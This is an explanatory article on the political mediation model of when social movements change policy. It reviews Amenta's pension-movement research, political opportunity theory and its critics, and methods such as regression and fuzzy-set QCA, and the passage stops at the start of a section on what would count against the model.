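# The Political Mediation Model of When Social Movements Change Policy

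## What it means for a movement to change policy

The political mediation model is a theory in political sociology about when social movements change government policy. According to the model, a movement's pressure works mainly when something in the political setting also gives officials a reason to respond. The sociologist Edwin Amenta and colleagues built the model from the American campaign for old-age pensions in the 1930s and 1940s, and scholars have since tested versions of it on civil rights, environmental, antinuclear and peace movements. To test it, researchers have to define what a movement is and what counts as changing policy, and separate the movement's effect from the effects of other events at the time.

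### Movements and the stages of policy

A social movement is sustained collective action in which ordinary people and their organisations, lacking routine political power, seek change, often through the state. The Russell Sage Foundation's page for *Changing Minds*, a book by Francesca Polletta and Amenta, defines movements as "organized efforts by relatively powerless people to change society". Sociologists use "challenger" for a movement organisation that makes demands on the state.

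*The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) counts lobbying, lawsuits and press conferences among challengers' activities, alongside marches and civil disobedience. It does not count the American Medical Association or the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members already have a secure place in politics, as movement organizations. It also treats public opinion as separate from the movement, because opinion may influence officials on its own.

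Paul Burstein (1999), in *How Social Movements Matter*, disputed this boundary. He argued that the usual marks of a movement, such as unconventional tactics or weak ties to government, are all matters of degree, and that nobody has said where an interest group ends and a movement begins. He would call both "interest organizations" and explain them with one theory. He is right that the differences are matters of degree, since a challenger that gains regular access to ministers gradually becomes more like an ordinary lobby. But movements' influence is puzzling because they lack routine power, so the distinction is worth keeping even without a sharp boundary.

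Amenta and colleagues divide policymaking into four stages: setting the agenda, drafting the content, passing the policy and implementing it. To see how these differ, suppose that residents of old neighbourhoods in one American state organise to get lead water pipes removed from their homes.

- **Agenda setting.** The residents pack public meetings until the legislature's health committee, which had never discussed pipes, schedules a hearing.
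- **Content.** The committee's draft bill pays for new pipes in schools only. The residents' organisation persuades the drafters to add private homes.
- **Passage.** Two senators in close seats had planned to vote no. They change their minds when the organisation starts signing up voters in their districts.
- **Implementation.** The state water agency has to hire contractors and keep to a timetable. When it falls behind, the residents sue.

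A movement can influence one stage of the policy process without influencing the next. In a chapter of the same 1999 book, Amenta and Young describe this in terms of expected value. Getting an issue onto the agenda raises the chance of some benefit, improving the bill's content increases the benefit, and winning over legislators raises the chance that the bill becomes law. If the pipe bill covers 100,000 homes and has a 20 per cent chance of passing, its expected value is 20,000 homes. Widening it to 150,000 homes without hurting its chances raises that to 30,000. If the bill then fails, the residents get nothing, even though they influenced the process.

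Bosi, Giugni and Uba (2016) reviewed the field in *The Consequences of Social Movements* and reported that movements have more effect early in the policy process, when the agenda is set, than on the adoption or implementation of policy. A movement may therefore look stronger in a study that counts only hearings than in one that counts only laws.

### From success to collective benefits

William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) was the first systematic attempt to measure what movements achieve. Gamson drew a random sample of 53 American challengers active up to 1945 and scored each on two kinds of success. "Acceptance" meant that the authorities came to treat the organisation as a legitimate voice for its group, and "new advantages" meant that most of its programme came about. He called the outcome a full response if a challenger gained both, co-optation if it gained only acceptance,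 preemption if it gained only new advantages, and collapse if it gained neither.

Gamson's scoring is clear and easy to apply, and it suits a movement with one big demand, such as votes for women, but it works less well for others. A challenger with a sweeping programme can fail to get it enacted and still win a great deal for the people it represents, as the pension campaign may have done when Congress passed the Social Security Act instead of the campaign's own plan. That result would be scored as a failure, while a challenger that asked for very little and got all of it would be scored as a success.

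The scheme can also count gains that a movement did not cause. Gamson counted new advantages if the programme was mostly in place within fifteen years of the challenge's end, whoever had put it there. Amenta and colleagues describe John Skrentny's work on affirmative action in the United States, which found that Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians all gained from Labor Department rules on hiring, though the organisations representing them had made little effort to get the rules. White ethnic groups campaigned to be included but failed because of how policymakers saw them.

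Amenta and Young therefore proposed a different standard, the collective benefit, which is a gain that reaches a whole group whether or not its members took part in the movement. Examples include a pension law and a more respectful name for the group in official documents. They rank these benefits by how long they last and what they make possible. One-off gains rank lowest, such as the early payment in 1936 of the bonuses owed to American veterans of the First World War. Most challengers seek a mid-ranked benefit, a programme that keeps paying out unless somebody repeals it. The largest gains, such as the right to vote, make all of a group's later campaigning more productive. The scale also includes losses, since a campaign can provoke repression or a hostile law and leave its group worse off than before. Acceptance no longer counts as a goal. Access to officials may help a group or may lead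 its leaders to sell it out, and researchers have to investigate which happens.

The new standard requires more judgement from the researcher, who has to decide who the beneficiaries are. This is awkward for some movements. Amenta and Young ask, for example, whether an animal rights campaign should be judged by what it does for animals or for animal lovers. The researcher also has to decide what is really in the group's interest, which its members may dispute. Amenta and Young advise starting from the challenger's own demands, working out what those would have given the group, and then looking for other measures that would also have helped it. The extra judgement seems worthwhile because the standard can register a partial victory.

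### Would it have happened anyway?

A movement influenced a policy, whatever benefit the policy provides, only if the policy would have been absent, weaker or later without the movement. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the movement, so its influence is hard to establish. Giugni and Bosi (2012), in *The Impact of Protest Movements on the Establishment*, call this difficulty of causal attribution the most fundamental problem in the field.

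A movement's influence is also hard to isolate because the things that produce protest often produce policy too. Suppose the pipe campaign began after lead poisoned several hundred children in one city. The poisoning would have angered parents and also alarmed legislators who never met a protester. An economic slump, a new governing party or a shift in public opinion can likewise prompt both protest and legislation. In such cases the two rise together even if the protest had no effect.

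Many researchers had assumed that the American women's movement increased support in Congress for women's issues. Suh (2012) reports in *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond* that when Sarah Soule and colleagues tested this idea on data for 1956 to 1979, the link turned out to be spurious. Women's growing participation in paid work had both helped the movement and improved women's position.

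A movement's effects are also hard to measure because they can take years to appear and can later disappear. Giugni and Bosi give the example of the French student protests of May 1968, which brought an education reform that July. Revisions had already weakened the reform by September, so a researcher who looked only at the results through July would report a success.

**Regression with controls** is the most common response. The researcher collects figures for many places or years on the movement's size or activity, the policy outcome and the rival causes, then estimates how much the outcome varies with the movement when the rival causes are held constant. For example, a researcher could test whether states with larger residents' organisations replaced more pipes than states with the same party in power, the same income and the same level of poisoning. This method can control only for what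 someone has measured, and it can be unclear what a measure represents. Burstein describes a study of abortion policy in which public opinion predicted what states did until the researchers added membership of NARAL, an abortion rights organisation. Opinion was then no longer a statistically significant predictor, while membership was a strong one. The organisation may have had power of its own, but the researchers took membership as a sign of how intensely people in the state felt, which would make it another measure of public opinion. Without a separate measure of intensity, they could not tell which interpretation was right.

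In **historical tracing**, researchers use letters, testimony, drafts, news reports and memoirs to see whether the movement changed leaders' plans, the text of a bill, the votes of key legislators or the way an agency carried out the law. Evidence from before the movement matters as much as evidence from after it. If the governor's papers held a complete pipe bill dated a year before the first public meeting, the residents could not claim to have put pipes on the agenda, though they might still have widened the bill or saved it from defeat. Tracing is also the best way to find slow effects, which a statistical model built around quick reactions will miss. But a single history usually contains more possible causes than the documents can rule out.

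Comparing cases helps rule out other explanations for a policy change. A researcher might compare two states with similar politics and water conditions where residents organised in only one, or follow a single movement through places where it used different tactics. Good comparisons are hard to find, and the choice of cases can bias the result. Amenta and colleagues reviewed 45 journal articles from 2001 to 2009 that covered 54 movements, 31 of which belonged to five of the largest American movement families. For the three families with the most press coverage, 3 of 24 analyses found weak or no influence. For all the others, 13 of 30 found weak, no or negative influence. The literature therefore probably overstates what an average movement achieves.

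The methods work best together, since comparison can rule out rival explanations and tracing can show how an effect came about. Bosi and colleagues also wanted more random sampling of the kind Gamson had used. They wanted experiments too, which as far as they knew nobody had yet used to study how movement tactics affect policy.

### Reading combinations of conditions

In the political mediation model, policy change depends on pressure combined with a receptive setting. Regression can test a few such combinations, but it becomes unwieldy when a policy may require four or five conditions at once, or when different combinations lead to the same policy in different places. Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which the sociologist Charles Ragin devised, is used to find combinations of conditions that reliably accompany an outcome.

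QCA has its own shorthand. A capital letter means that a condition is present and a lower-case letter that it is absent. An asterisk means "and", and a plus sign means "or". Let M stand for strong mobilisation, A for an institutional ally (an official, party or agency inside government that favours the aim) and S for a poisoning scandal. The formula

M\*A + m\*S

then describes two routes to a pipe law: strong mobilisation together with an ally, or a scandal without strong mobilisation.

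In the simplest version, each condition is either present or absent. The fuzzy-set version (fsQCA) allows partial membership, from 0 for fully out to 1 for fully in, with 0.5 as the point where a case is as much in as out. The score for a condition's absence is 1 minus the score for its presence. "And" takes the lower of two scores and "or" takes the higher, so a state with 0.8 on mobilisation and 0.3 on allies scores 0.3 on the combination of both (M\*A).

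Two numbers then sum up how well a condition, or a combination of them, fits the outcome. Take three invented states:

| State | Condition | Outcome | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

**Consistency** measures how reliably the outcome accompanies the condition. It is the sum of the smaller scores divided by the sum of the condition scores, which here is 1.4 / 1.6 = 0.875. A score of 1 would mean that no state scored higher on the condition than on the outcome. The result is lower only because State B scores 0.2 higher on the condition. In *Set Relations in Social Research* (2006), Ragin suggests that below about 0.75 it becomes hard to maintain that the pattern exists at all, so 0.875 would pass. In his *QCA Research Notes* (2024), he still calls consistency scores fundamental to the practice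 of QCA.

**Coverage** is the same 1.4 divided by the sum of the outcome scores (1.4 / 2.0 = 0.70), which means the condition accounts for 70 per cent of the outcome. Most of the remainder comes from state C, which scores high on the outcome but low on the condition and so must have reached the outcome some other way. In QCA, state C lowers coverage but not consistency, because the condition can be one route to the outcome without being the only one. In a correlation, state C would count as an error and weaken the result.

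The consistency calculation comes first because coverage is meaningless for a route that does not reliably lead to the outcome. A highly consistent route can still be trivial if it accounts for few of the cases with that outcome. Ragin gives two made-up tables in which about 96 per cent of people with high educational achievement avoid poverty. They make up a third of everyone who avoids poverty in one table, but only about 3 per cent in the other.

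Three states would be far too few for a real study. Ragin would trust 17 matching cases out of 20 more than three out of three, which could be luck. The results can also mislead if nearly every state scores high on the outcome, because almost any condition will then look consistent with it. The researcher assigns the scores, so the scoring rules need to be open to inspection. A consistent pattern is also only one piece of evidence for a cause. Someone would still have to check the archives in state A to find out whether the legislators acted because of the residents.

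## The political opportunity view

Before the political mediation model, scholars who tied movements to politics mostly used the idea of political opportunity, meaning a feature or change of the political context that makes collective action easier or more likely to succeed. The idea filled a gap in earlier research, where the political process "fell between two stools", as the political scientist Sidney Tarrow wrote in *National politics and collective action*. European researchers had traced movements to advanced capitalism and collective identities, while Americans had studied individual attitudes and the groups that organised protest.

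### Protest in 43 American cities

The political scientist Peter Eisinger was the first to use the idea explicitly in a study of protest. In *The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities* (1972), a working paper that became a journal article in 1973, he asked why some cities had more protest than others. He argued that people's political behaviour depends on both their own resources and the "openings, weak spots, barriers, and resources of the political system itself", which he called the structure of political opportunities. In an open structure, groups can win representation and the government responds to them, whereas in a closed one, a few people hold power and the government ignores everyone else.

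Eisinger compared two hypotheses. If frustration causes protest, the most closed cities should have the most of it. If impatience causes it, protest should peak in partly open cities, where people have seen the government give way on some things and are tired of waiting for the rest. People in a fully closed city expect repression and see no point in protesting, while people in a fully open one can get what they want by asking.

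Eisinger's assistants read six months of newspapers from 1968 for 43 cities with populations between 100,000 and one million. They found 120 protests against local government, most often against the schools. They did not count riots, campus protests or antiwar protests. Milwaukee had 11 protests and five cities had none.

Some signs of openness were associated with more protest. Of the cities with an elected mayor, who has to please voters, 65 per cent had three or more protests, compared with 31 per cent of the cities run by an appointed manager. Black residents protested more where their share of council seats came closer to their share of the population. But protest was also more common where few people worked as managers, proprietors or officials, which Eisinger took as a sign that few people had the skills and status that bring power. It was also more common where crime was high, which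 he took as a sign that the government could not solve the city's problems. Protest therefore seemed to be common where open and closed features were mixed.

The evidence for this curve is fairly weak. The form of government accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in protest, and crime is a loose measure of how closed a government is. Eisinger also had no data over time, so he could not show that protest rose as a city opened up. He thought the data gave strong grounds for rejecting the frustration hypothesis but only moderate support for the curve. *The Conditions of Racial Violence in American Cities* (1978) later proposed a similar curve for riots, which Eisinger had expected to have different causes.

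Eisinger also found that officials met or spoke to the protesters in 58 per cent of cases and made concessions in 15 per cent. He did not examine whether the cities with the most protest also made the most concessions.

### Threat, organisation and belief

In the late 1970s the sociologist Charles Tilly paired opportunity with threat. A group has an opportunity when the government or a rival is vulnerable to its claims, and it faces a threat when others are likely to make claims that would damage its interests. Either can prompt a group to act, but Tilly expected threat to produce more action than the same amount of opportunity. The residents with lead pipes, for example, might organise because a sympathetic governor has taken office, or because a hostile one plans to stop testing their water. More residents might well protest under the hostile governor, but that governor is less likely to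 sign a pipe bill.

The sociologist Doug McAdam put opportunity into a broader model in a 1982 book on black protest in the United States, which he also used to explain the civil rights laws of the 1960s. In this political process model, a movement emerges when three things come together:

- **Expanding opportunities.** For black Americans these included the collapse of the cotton economy, migration to places where they could vote, and a decline in lynching.
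- **Organisation.** A group needs existing bodies, such as churches and colleges, through which to recruit people and spread news.
- **A shared belief that change is possible.** People have to see their situation as unjust and expect that acting together could alter it. McAdam called this "cognitive liberation".

People who are unorganised or resigned to their situation will not use a political opening. The model therefore explains why groups in similar political circumstances may behave differently, which opportunity alone cannot explain.

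Herbert Kitschelt used political opportunity to explain what movements win as well as how they act. In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), he compared campaigns against nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. The campaigners had similar aims and at first faced similar alliances of industry and officials, so differences in outcome could plausibly come from differences between the states. He classified each state by how open it was to new demands and how well it could carry out its policies.

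| | Open to new demands | Closed to new demands |
|---|---|---|
| Strong capacity to carry out policy | Sweden | France |
| Weak capacity to carry out policy | United States | West Germany |

On this account, a state's openness mainly shapes tactics. Campaigners in open states work through parties, hearings and other official channels, while those in closed states turn more readily to confrontation. A state's capacity affects whether policies are carried out. A strong state can carry out a movement's demands if it accepts them, but it can also push through an unpopular programme. In a weak state, opponents have more places to obstruct a policy.

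France kept to its nuclear programme, while Sweden and West Germany retreated from a full commitment to nuclear power. *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*, an article in Resources, describes how German opponents used the courts and the federal system to delay construction. But according to Kitschelt, no appeals court in West Germany or the United States had permanently revoked a nuclear plant's licence.

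Kitschelt's four countries are too few for a firm conclusion, and Kolb criticizes their selection in *Protest and Opportunities*. All four had strong antinuclear movements, so the comparison cannot show how much a movement's strength matters. It also omits countries such as Denmark and Ireland, where campaigners stopped nuclear power before any plant was built. Kitschelt also left out public opinion, which could have influenced nuclear policy on its own.

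In the 1990s Tarrow combined such findings into a list of the changes that matter most: wider access to political participation, shifting alignments among those who govern, divisions within the elite, and influential allies. McAdam's version included the state's capacity and willingness to repress. Tarrow thought these conditions mattered because they change people's expectations. When ministers quarrel in public or a senator takes up a cause, people who had thought protest pointless may decide it could work.

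### One explanation for two outcomes

Scholars can use each item on Tarrow's list to explain both why people mobilise and why they win. A divided elite encourages protesters, and one faction may then take up their demands to gain an advantage over the other. An ally in the legislature gives people a reason to join and can also introduce a bill. Explaining both outcomes with the same conditions is attractively simple, and Amenta and colleagues recount that scholars of policy effects began by assuming that the circumstances that helped challengers mobilise would also help them change policy.

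That assumption fails when people protest because of a threat. Meyer and Minkoff (2004), in *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*, cite David Meyer's earlier work on the American movement against nuclear weapons. Activists found it easiest to reach a wide public when government policy was most bellicose and the ordinary routes to influence seemed closed. They were also least likely to get the policies they wanted at those times. Other researchers saw a similar pattern among environmentalists, opponents of military intervention and both sides of the abortion dispute. In all these cases, large protests might reflect how alarmed people are more than how close the government is to giving way.

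The movements of black Americans and of women are two of the most studied cases. In both, Meyer and Minkoff point out, the chances of mobilising and the chances of changing policy rose at roughly the same time. A researcher who looked only at those movements could easily mistake the two kinds of opportunity for one.

Allies can also help with one outcome and hurt the other. The political scientist Hanspeter Kriesi observed that a powerful ally may bring a movement resources while reducing its independence, and that regular access to officials may alienate some of its supporters. A movement that gains access to a minister might win a better bill but lose members. These results don't make the theory's list of conditions wrong, but a single scale from "closed" to "open" cannot represent both.

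### Goodwin and Jasper's objection

The sociologists Jeff Goodwin and James Jasper made the best-known attack on the whole approach in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine* (1999). They called the approach's main claims "tautological, trivial, inadequate, or just plain wrong", depending on how one reads them.

Their argument is about how widely to define opportunity. If it means anything that gives people the chance to act together, then every movement has had an opportunity by definition, since a movement consists of people acting together. Researchers can avoid this by keeping to a short list of opportunities, such as McAdam's, but the short list does not explain enough, so they add to it. One analyst of the 1989 revolts in Eastern Europe added the legitimacy of the state and the international environment. Another, writing on the American movement for peace in Central America, included President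 Reagan's preoccupation with the region, even though the movement had formed to oppose his policy there. If a grievance can count as an opportunity, it is hard to imagine a movement that arose without an opportunity.

Goodwin and Jasper also gave examples of movements that grew as opportunities shrank. The American gay rights movement took off in 1969, after Richard Nixon's election had ended a long period of Democratic strength in presidential politics. McAdam had conceded that expanding opportunities could hardly explain it. In Central America, indiscriminate state violence at first drew more people into opposition. Goodwin and Jasper also objected that the theory treated choices as fixed structures. They noted, for example, that the American government is less likely to send troops against strikers than it was a century ago, even though it has far more capacity for repression.

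Tarrow (1999), in *Paradigm Warriors*, replied that the two critics had attacked a caricature. Eight pages before the passage they quoted, his book had explained movements by opportunities together with familiar forms of protest, social networks and shared understandings. This is a fair answer to the charge that the theory relies on only one cause, but a weaker answer to the charge about definitions. A researcher could still look back at a successful movement and label whatever preceded it an opportunity, a danger Tarrow acknowledged in the same article.

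Others responded by changing the theory or testing it. McAdam (2001), in *Beyond Structural Analysis*, addressed the complaint about structural bias and called for a more dynamic account. Goldstone (2004), in *More social movements or fewer?*, wanted to replace opportunity structures with the relations among movements, officials, allies, opponents and the public. Jenkins, Jacobs and Agnone (2003), in *Political Opportunities and African-American Protest, 1948–1997*, compared political conditions with the yearly frequency of black protest and found evidence that divided government expanded opportunities for it. Comparisons like this can show that the theory is wrong, unlike labeling conditions as opportunities afterwards.

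### Separate measures for separate outcomes

Meyer and Minkoff accepted that the concept had become too loose, so they tested two more precise versions of it on the American civil rights movement from 1955 to 1985. Their outcomes were the yearly numbers of protests and new civil rights organisations, and yearly federal spending on the Commission on Civil Rights. The "structural" version covered real changes in access and power, such as black voter registration and control of the presidency. The "signal" version covered visible signs that activists might read as encouragement, such as Supreme Court rulings and the number of black members of Congress. Most of these signals were measured a year earlier than the outcomes, to allow time for the news to take effect.

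Some results of the structural version, with the other conditions held constant, were as follows.

| Condition | Protests | New organisations | Commission spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic president | More | More | More |
| Years after 1965 | No clear effect | No clear effect | More |
| Presidential election year | No clear effect | More | No clear effect |
| Higher civil rights spending | Fewer | No clear effect | Not tested |
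| More protest | No clear effect | No clear effect | More |

Only a Democratic president was associated with more of all three. More protest predicted higher spending, but higher spending predicted less protest, perhaps because people who were getting results through institutions had less reason to march. In the signal version, each additional black member of Congress was associated with about 15 per cent fewer protests, and none of the signals predicted spending. Activists may watch for encouraging signs that have no bearing on what the government will do. Meyer and Minkoff concluded that anyone using the concept has to ask "political opportunity for what".

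Their individual results deserve less confidence than that conclusion. They had only 31 yearly observations to separate the effects of many overlapping conditions. Their measure of Democratic strength in Congress included southern Democrats who opposed civil rights. Kolb objects most to the spending figures, because one commission's budget may be a poor measure of the movement's effect on policy. A condition that did not affect that budget might still have affected the laws.

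Findings in the wider literature are similarly uneven. The sociologist Ruud Koopmans notes that repression and left-wing government sometimes have opposite effects in different studies, though he thinks using the concept of political opportunity more precisely could resolve some of the inconsistency. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb later studied antinuclear movements in 18 countries and found that the opportunities that mattered depended on the movement's goal. This makes some of the contradictions less surprising, since a condition that helps campaigners block a power plant may not help them pass a law.

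Later theorists kept the central idea that a movement's results depend partly on conditions it does not control, including voting rights, the party in power and allies in office. They also kept Tilly's point that threats mobilise people. They largely dropped the assumption that whatever helps a group mobilise also helps it win, and the hope that one list of favourable conditions would fit every movement and outcome. According to Amenta and colleagues, recent research suggests that a movement needs high mobilisation to gain influence, but that the conditions and activities that spur mobilisation often cause problems once an issue is on the agenda. Researchers therefore began to study which kinds of action work in which political settings, the question that Amenta's political mediation model addresses.

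## The political mediation view

A movement can choose its tactics and recruit members, but legislators, executives, administrators and judges decide whether it gets the policy it wants, and the movement is only one of many influences on them. Amenta and colleagues contrast this with people chipping in for a pizza, who get the pizza once they have the money. A movement with plenty of money and members still has to get officials to act. The political mediation model sets out when officials are likely to do so.

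### Why officials respond

In the model, officials respond to a movement when they see that it could advance or obstruct their own goals. Politicians want to win the next election and act on their party's principles and their personal values. Administrators want support for their agencies' work. A movement can offer politicians a new bloc of voters or threaten to help their opponents, and it can back an agency that wants to do more.

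Large numbers matter mainly because they indicate votes. Suppose 4,000 people in one state senator's district join the campaign against lead pipes, and the senator won the last election by 2,500 votes. Joining takes time and money, so the senator can infer that many of these people care enough about pipes to base their vote on the issue. They would worry the senator less if they lived outside the district.

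The political scientist Theda Skocpol has made a similar point about Congress, whose members represent districts. As Amenta and colleagues summarise her argument, a mass organisation needs members spread widely across the country, which recent advocacy groups with a Washington office and members only on paper often lack. In *What Drives Progressive Policy?*, Amenta and Elliott (2019) measured the early strength of the pension movement by the number of local clubs per congressional district. They treated a state as more mobilised than not once it reached 30 clubs per district.

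The senator's decision depends on more than the size of the movement. A senator who already wants to replace the pipes may need only some evidence of public support, while one who depends on donations from water companies may put up with 4,000 angry people unless they can make the senator lose an election.

### Limited protest and assertive action

The best tactics depend on who is in office. If the party in power supports the movement, and the relevant agency is professional and also supportive, Amenta and colleagues think that limited or symbolic protest will probably be enough. Without such support, a movement needs assertive action, which threatens officials' positions or takes decisions out of their hands.

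Electoral campaigns are the most widely available kind of assertive action. A movement can endorse candidates, run its own or work to defeat its opponents. The threat of defeat can influence officials before anyone loses a seat. Amenta and Elliott cite research finding that officials supported the positions of the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, because they feared challengers in their own party's primaries.

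Movements in some American states can also use the initiative, a procedure for putting a proposed law directly to the voters. If the voters approve it, the policy changes even if the legislature is opposed. An initiative that fails can still move the issue up the political agenda.

Amenta and colleagues focus on how strong a sanction a tactic imposes on officials. Earlier scholars had usually divided tactics into disruptive ones and "assimilative" ones, which go through official channels, and had tended to assume that disruption was more influential. But a legislator may have more to fear from a conventional election campaign than from a sit-in. Amenta and colleagues also reject the search for "magic bullets", tactics or kinds of organisation that work everywhere. A rally that helps a friendly governor push a bill through may achieve nothing under a hostile one.

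Assertive action is harder to measure than to define. For the mid-1930s, Amenta and Elliott measured it by the share of a state's congressional delegation that won in 1936 with the pension movement's endorsement. This leaves out endorsed candidates who lost, so it measures successful action more than effort. It may also partly measure how favourable the state's politics already were, since voters who wanted generous pensions would have been more likely to elect these candidates. A link between this measure and generous pensions is therefore weaker evidence that the tactic worked than it first appears.

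### The formula

Amenta and Elliott write the model in the notation of QCA:

MOBILIZATION\*(ASSERTIVE + DEMOCRATIC + ADMINISTRATIVE)\*obstacles → PROGRESSIVE POLICY

In words, a well-organised movement is enough to produce progressive policy if at least one of three other conditions is present and there are no serious democratic obstacles. "Progressive policy" means state action that helps disadvantaged groups, usually at the expense of more powerful ones. The arrow means "is sufficient for", so the formula allows the same policy to come about in other ways.

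The three conditions in brackets are possible partners for mobilisation.

| Partner | Meaning in the pension study | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive action | Electing endorsed candidates, or putting pensions on the ballot | Officials risk losing their seats or their control of the decision |
| Democratic government | A Democratic governor and majorities in both houses | Sympathetic politicians can outvote their opponents |
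| Strong administration | A labour commissioner with long-standing power to make rules | Experienced officials can draft proposals and lobby for them |

Democratic obstacles, meaning restricted voting rights or patronage-based parties, weaken the link between a movement's numbers and officials' goals. In the 1930s, the eleven states of the former Confederacy kept black residents and many poor white residents from voting, so politicians there had little reason to fear them. Leaders of patronage-based parties win support by giving material rewards to individuals, and a general pension uses up money they could spend on those rewards. These leaders also fill agencies with unqualified loyalists, which makes it harder for administrators to help a movement.

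With fuzzy-set scores, a state's score on the whole formula is the lowest of its scores on the required parts. For example, a state might score 0.8 on mobilisation, 0.2 on assertive action, 0.7 on Democratic government, 0.4 on strong administration and 0.4 on obstacles. Mobilisation's best partner is Democratic government, at 0.7, and the absence of obstacles scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The state therefore scores 0.6 on the whole formula. A fairer voting law could raise that score by reducing the obstacles, but recruiting more members would not.

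Since any one partner is enough, a sympathetic party is helpful but not essential. Amenta and Elliott write that a left party in power may be a "functional equivalent" of assertive action. Residents who face an unsympathetic governor and a weak water agency could still win by threatening legislators' seats or getting a measure on pipes onto the ballot. The common summary that movements win when their allies hold office is therefore narrower than the model, and it also leaves out mobilisation, which the formula requires on every route.

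The formula and the verbal account do not match exactly. In the 2010 review by Amenta and colleagues, limited protest is likely to suffice when the party in power and the agency are both supportive, while in the formula the support of either is enough. A movement with a friendly governor and a feeble agency would need assertive action on a strict reading of the review, but not under the formula.

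The administrative condition measures an agency's power but not its sympathy for the movement. Amenta and Elliott assume that officials in domestic agencies try to fulfil their agencies' social mission. This is plausible for pensions, where both the movement and the administrators wanted a bigger programme. But a powerful agency would be a formidable opponent for a movement that wanted to end the agency's programme, as in Kitschelt's account of nuclear power in France. Anyone applying the formula to such a movement would also have to determine which side the agency was on.

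### Far-reaching national demands

Amenta and colleagues give a longer list of conditions for a national movement with far-reaching goals. In the United States, where a movement can rarely take control of the government through a party, they think it is likely to need all of the following:

- a favourable partisan context
- an issue that is already on the agenda
- strong organisation and mobilisation
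- credible claims, aimed at both elites and the general public
- plausible assertive action, such as electoral campaigns that punish opponents and help friends.

They expect similar requirements for attempts to change a group's basic position in politics, for example by winning the right to vote.

Two of these conditions, the agenda and credible claims, do not appear in the shorter formula, probably because they varied little among the states in the pension study. All the states had adopted old-age assistance laws by 1937, so pensions were on the agenda everywhere. The largest pension organisation, the Townsend Plan, changed its claims little over the years. A condition that is the same in every state cannot explain why some states paid more than others, even if no state could have paid generous pensions without it.

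The other difference is that the formula requires either a friendly party or assertive action, while the list requires both. This makes sense if larger demands need more support. Amenta and colleagues suggest that smaller changes, such as getting an issue onto the agenda or improving an existing policy, need few conditions. The states in the pension study were deciding how much to pay under a programme that the federal government helped to fund. A movement that wants a new national programme has to overcome more opposition, and a friendly majority may put other priorities first unless the movement can threaten some of its members.

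American institutions make it even harder for movements to change policy. Amenta and Young (1999), in *Democratic States and Social Movements*, point out that the president, Congress and the courts can all block one another, and that Congress divides its work among many committees. Movements usually need new laws, while established groups often need only to stop them, so a system with many places to block a bill favours established groups. Winner-take-all elections also make it hard to form a lasting new party. In Gamson's sample of American challengers, no new party won new advantages, and four out of five collapsed. Movements therefore mostly have to influence politicians in the existing parties.

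Movements have a harder time changing policy on issues where they are more likely to face powerful opponents. Amenta and colleagues single out military policy, issues tied to the main divisions in national politics, issues with high political or material stakes, and issues on which public opinion is very strong.

The items on the list can also conflict. The Townsend Plan recruited elderly people by promising $200 a month, and opponents then used that figure to reduce public support for its bill, which offered smaller payments. A demand that excites supporters may be hard for legislators or the wider public to take seriously.

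### How the model developed

Amenta, Bruce Carruthers and Yvonne Zylan used the term "political mediation model" in the title of a 1992 article about the Townsend movement. The rule about matching tactics to the political setting appears in *The Strategies and Contexts of Social Protest*, a 1999 article on California. Under this rule, mobilisation and limited protest bring benefits in favourable circumstances, while less favourable ones require more assertive action. The article used regression, historical evidence and comparisons of similar political systems, and found that the movement's impact on California's pensions varied as the model predicted.

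In *Age for Leisure?* (2005), Amenta, Neal Caren and Sheera Joy Olasky compared what the states paid in pensions and examined a 1939 Senate vote on pensions. They controlled for public opinion, which could have produced both the movement and the generous pensions. They argued that a movement's influence also depends on the type of influence it seeks. The formula with three partners comes from this study.

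Amenta's 2006 book, *When Movements Matter*, developed the theory at length and applied it to successive political battles over pensions. In a review of the book, Luders (2007) discussed it alongside one by Frances Fox Piven, who argued that disruptive protest lies behind the main advances in equality in American history. Luders described Piven's answer to whether movements matter as "an emphatic yes" and Amenta's as more qualified.

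Amenta and Elliott kept the 2005 formula in 2019 but tested it alongside several rivals, including the views that parties and agencies drive policy and that public opinion does. They also tested Marco Giugni's stricter version, which requires mobilisation, an allied government and favourable public opinion all at once. They combined restricted voting and patronage into one measure of obstacles, using the higher of each state's two scores. They also analysed the beginning and end of the period separately, whereas the 2005 study had averaged over all the years. The separate results make it easier to tell what led a state to adopt generous pensions from what kept them generous later.

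### Mediation and moderation

The model's name can confuse readers who know some statistics, because political context in the model is mainly what statisticians call a moderator, not a mediator. A mediator is a step through which a cause has its effect, while a moderator changes the size of the effect. If the residents' campaign elects a new governor who replaces the pipes, the governor is a mediator. If the governor was already in office, and the campaign achieves more than it would have under someone else, the governor is a moderator.

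A regression represents moderation with an interaction term, which multiplies two conditions together:

policy = a + b × movement + c × context + d × (movement × context)

The effect of one more unit of movement strength is then b + d × context. Suppose one unit is 1,000 members, policy is the number of homes with new pipes, and context is 0 under an unsympathetic government and 1 under a sympathetic one. If b is 100 and d is 400, another 1,000 members lead to new pipes in 100 more homes under the unsympathetic government and 500 more under the sympathetic one. A regression without the interaction term would give the same figure for both governments, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

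The same political condition can also be a mediator. If a movement helps elect a sympathetic governor, some of its later influence comes through that governor. A researcher who holds party control constant would remove this part of the movement's effect from the estimate and could underestimate the movement's influence.

The evidence that movements' effects vary with other conditions is fairly strong. Of the 50 positive effects in the articles that Amenta and colleagues reviewed, 47 varied with some other factor. Effects varied with the partisan context for 18 movements and with the stage of the legislative process for 6, and another 11 findings involved different kinds of tactics. The figures give less support to the political mediation model itself, because many of those factors are not in its formula. Journals may also be more likely to publish articles that find an interaction. Two of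 the articles tested for interactions and found none that were statistically significant.

### What would count against the model

Goodwin and Jasper argued that political opportunity theory can explain anything after the fact. The same criticism can be made of a theory with several routes to the same result. A researcher who finds a generous policy can look for a friendly party, then a strong agency, then an election campaign, and will often find at least one.

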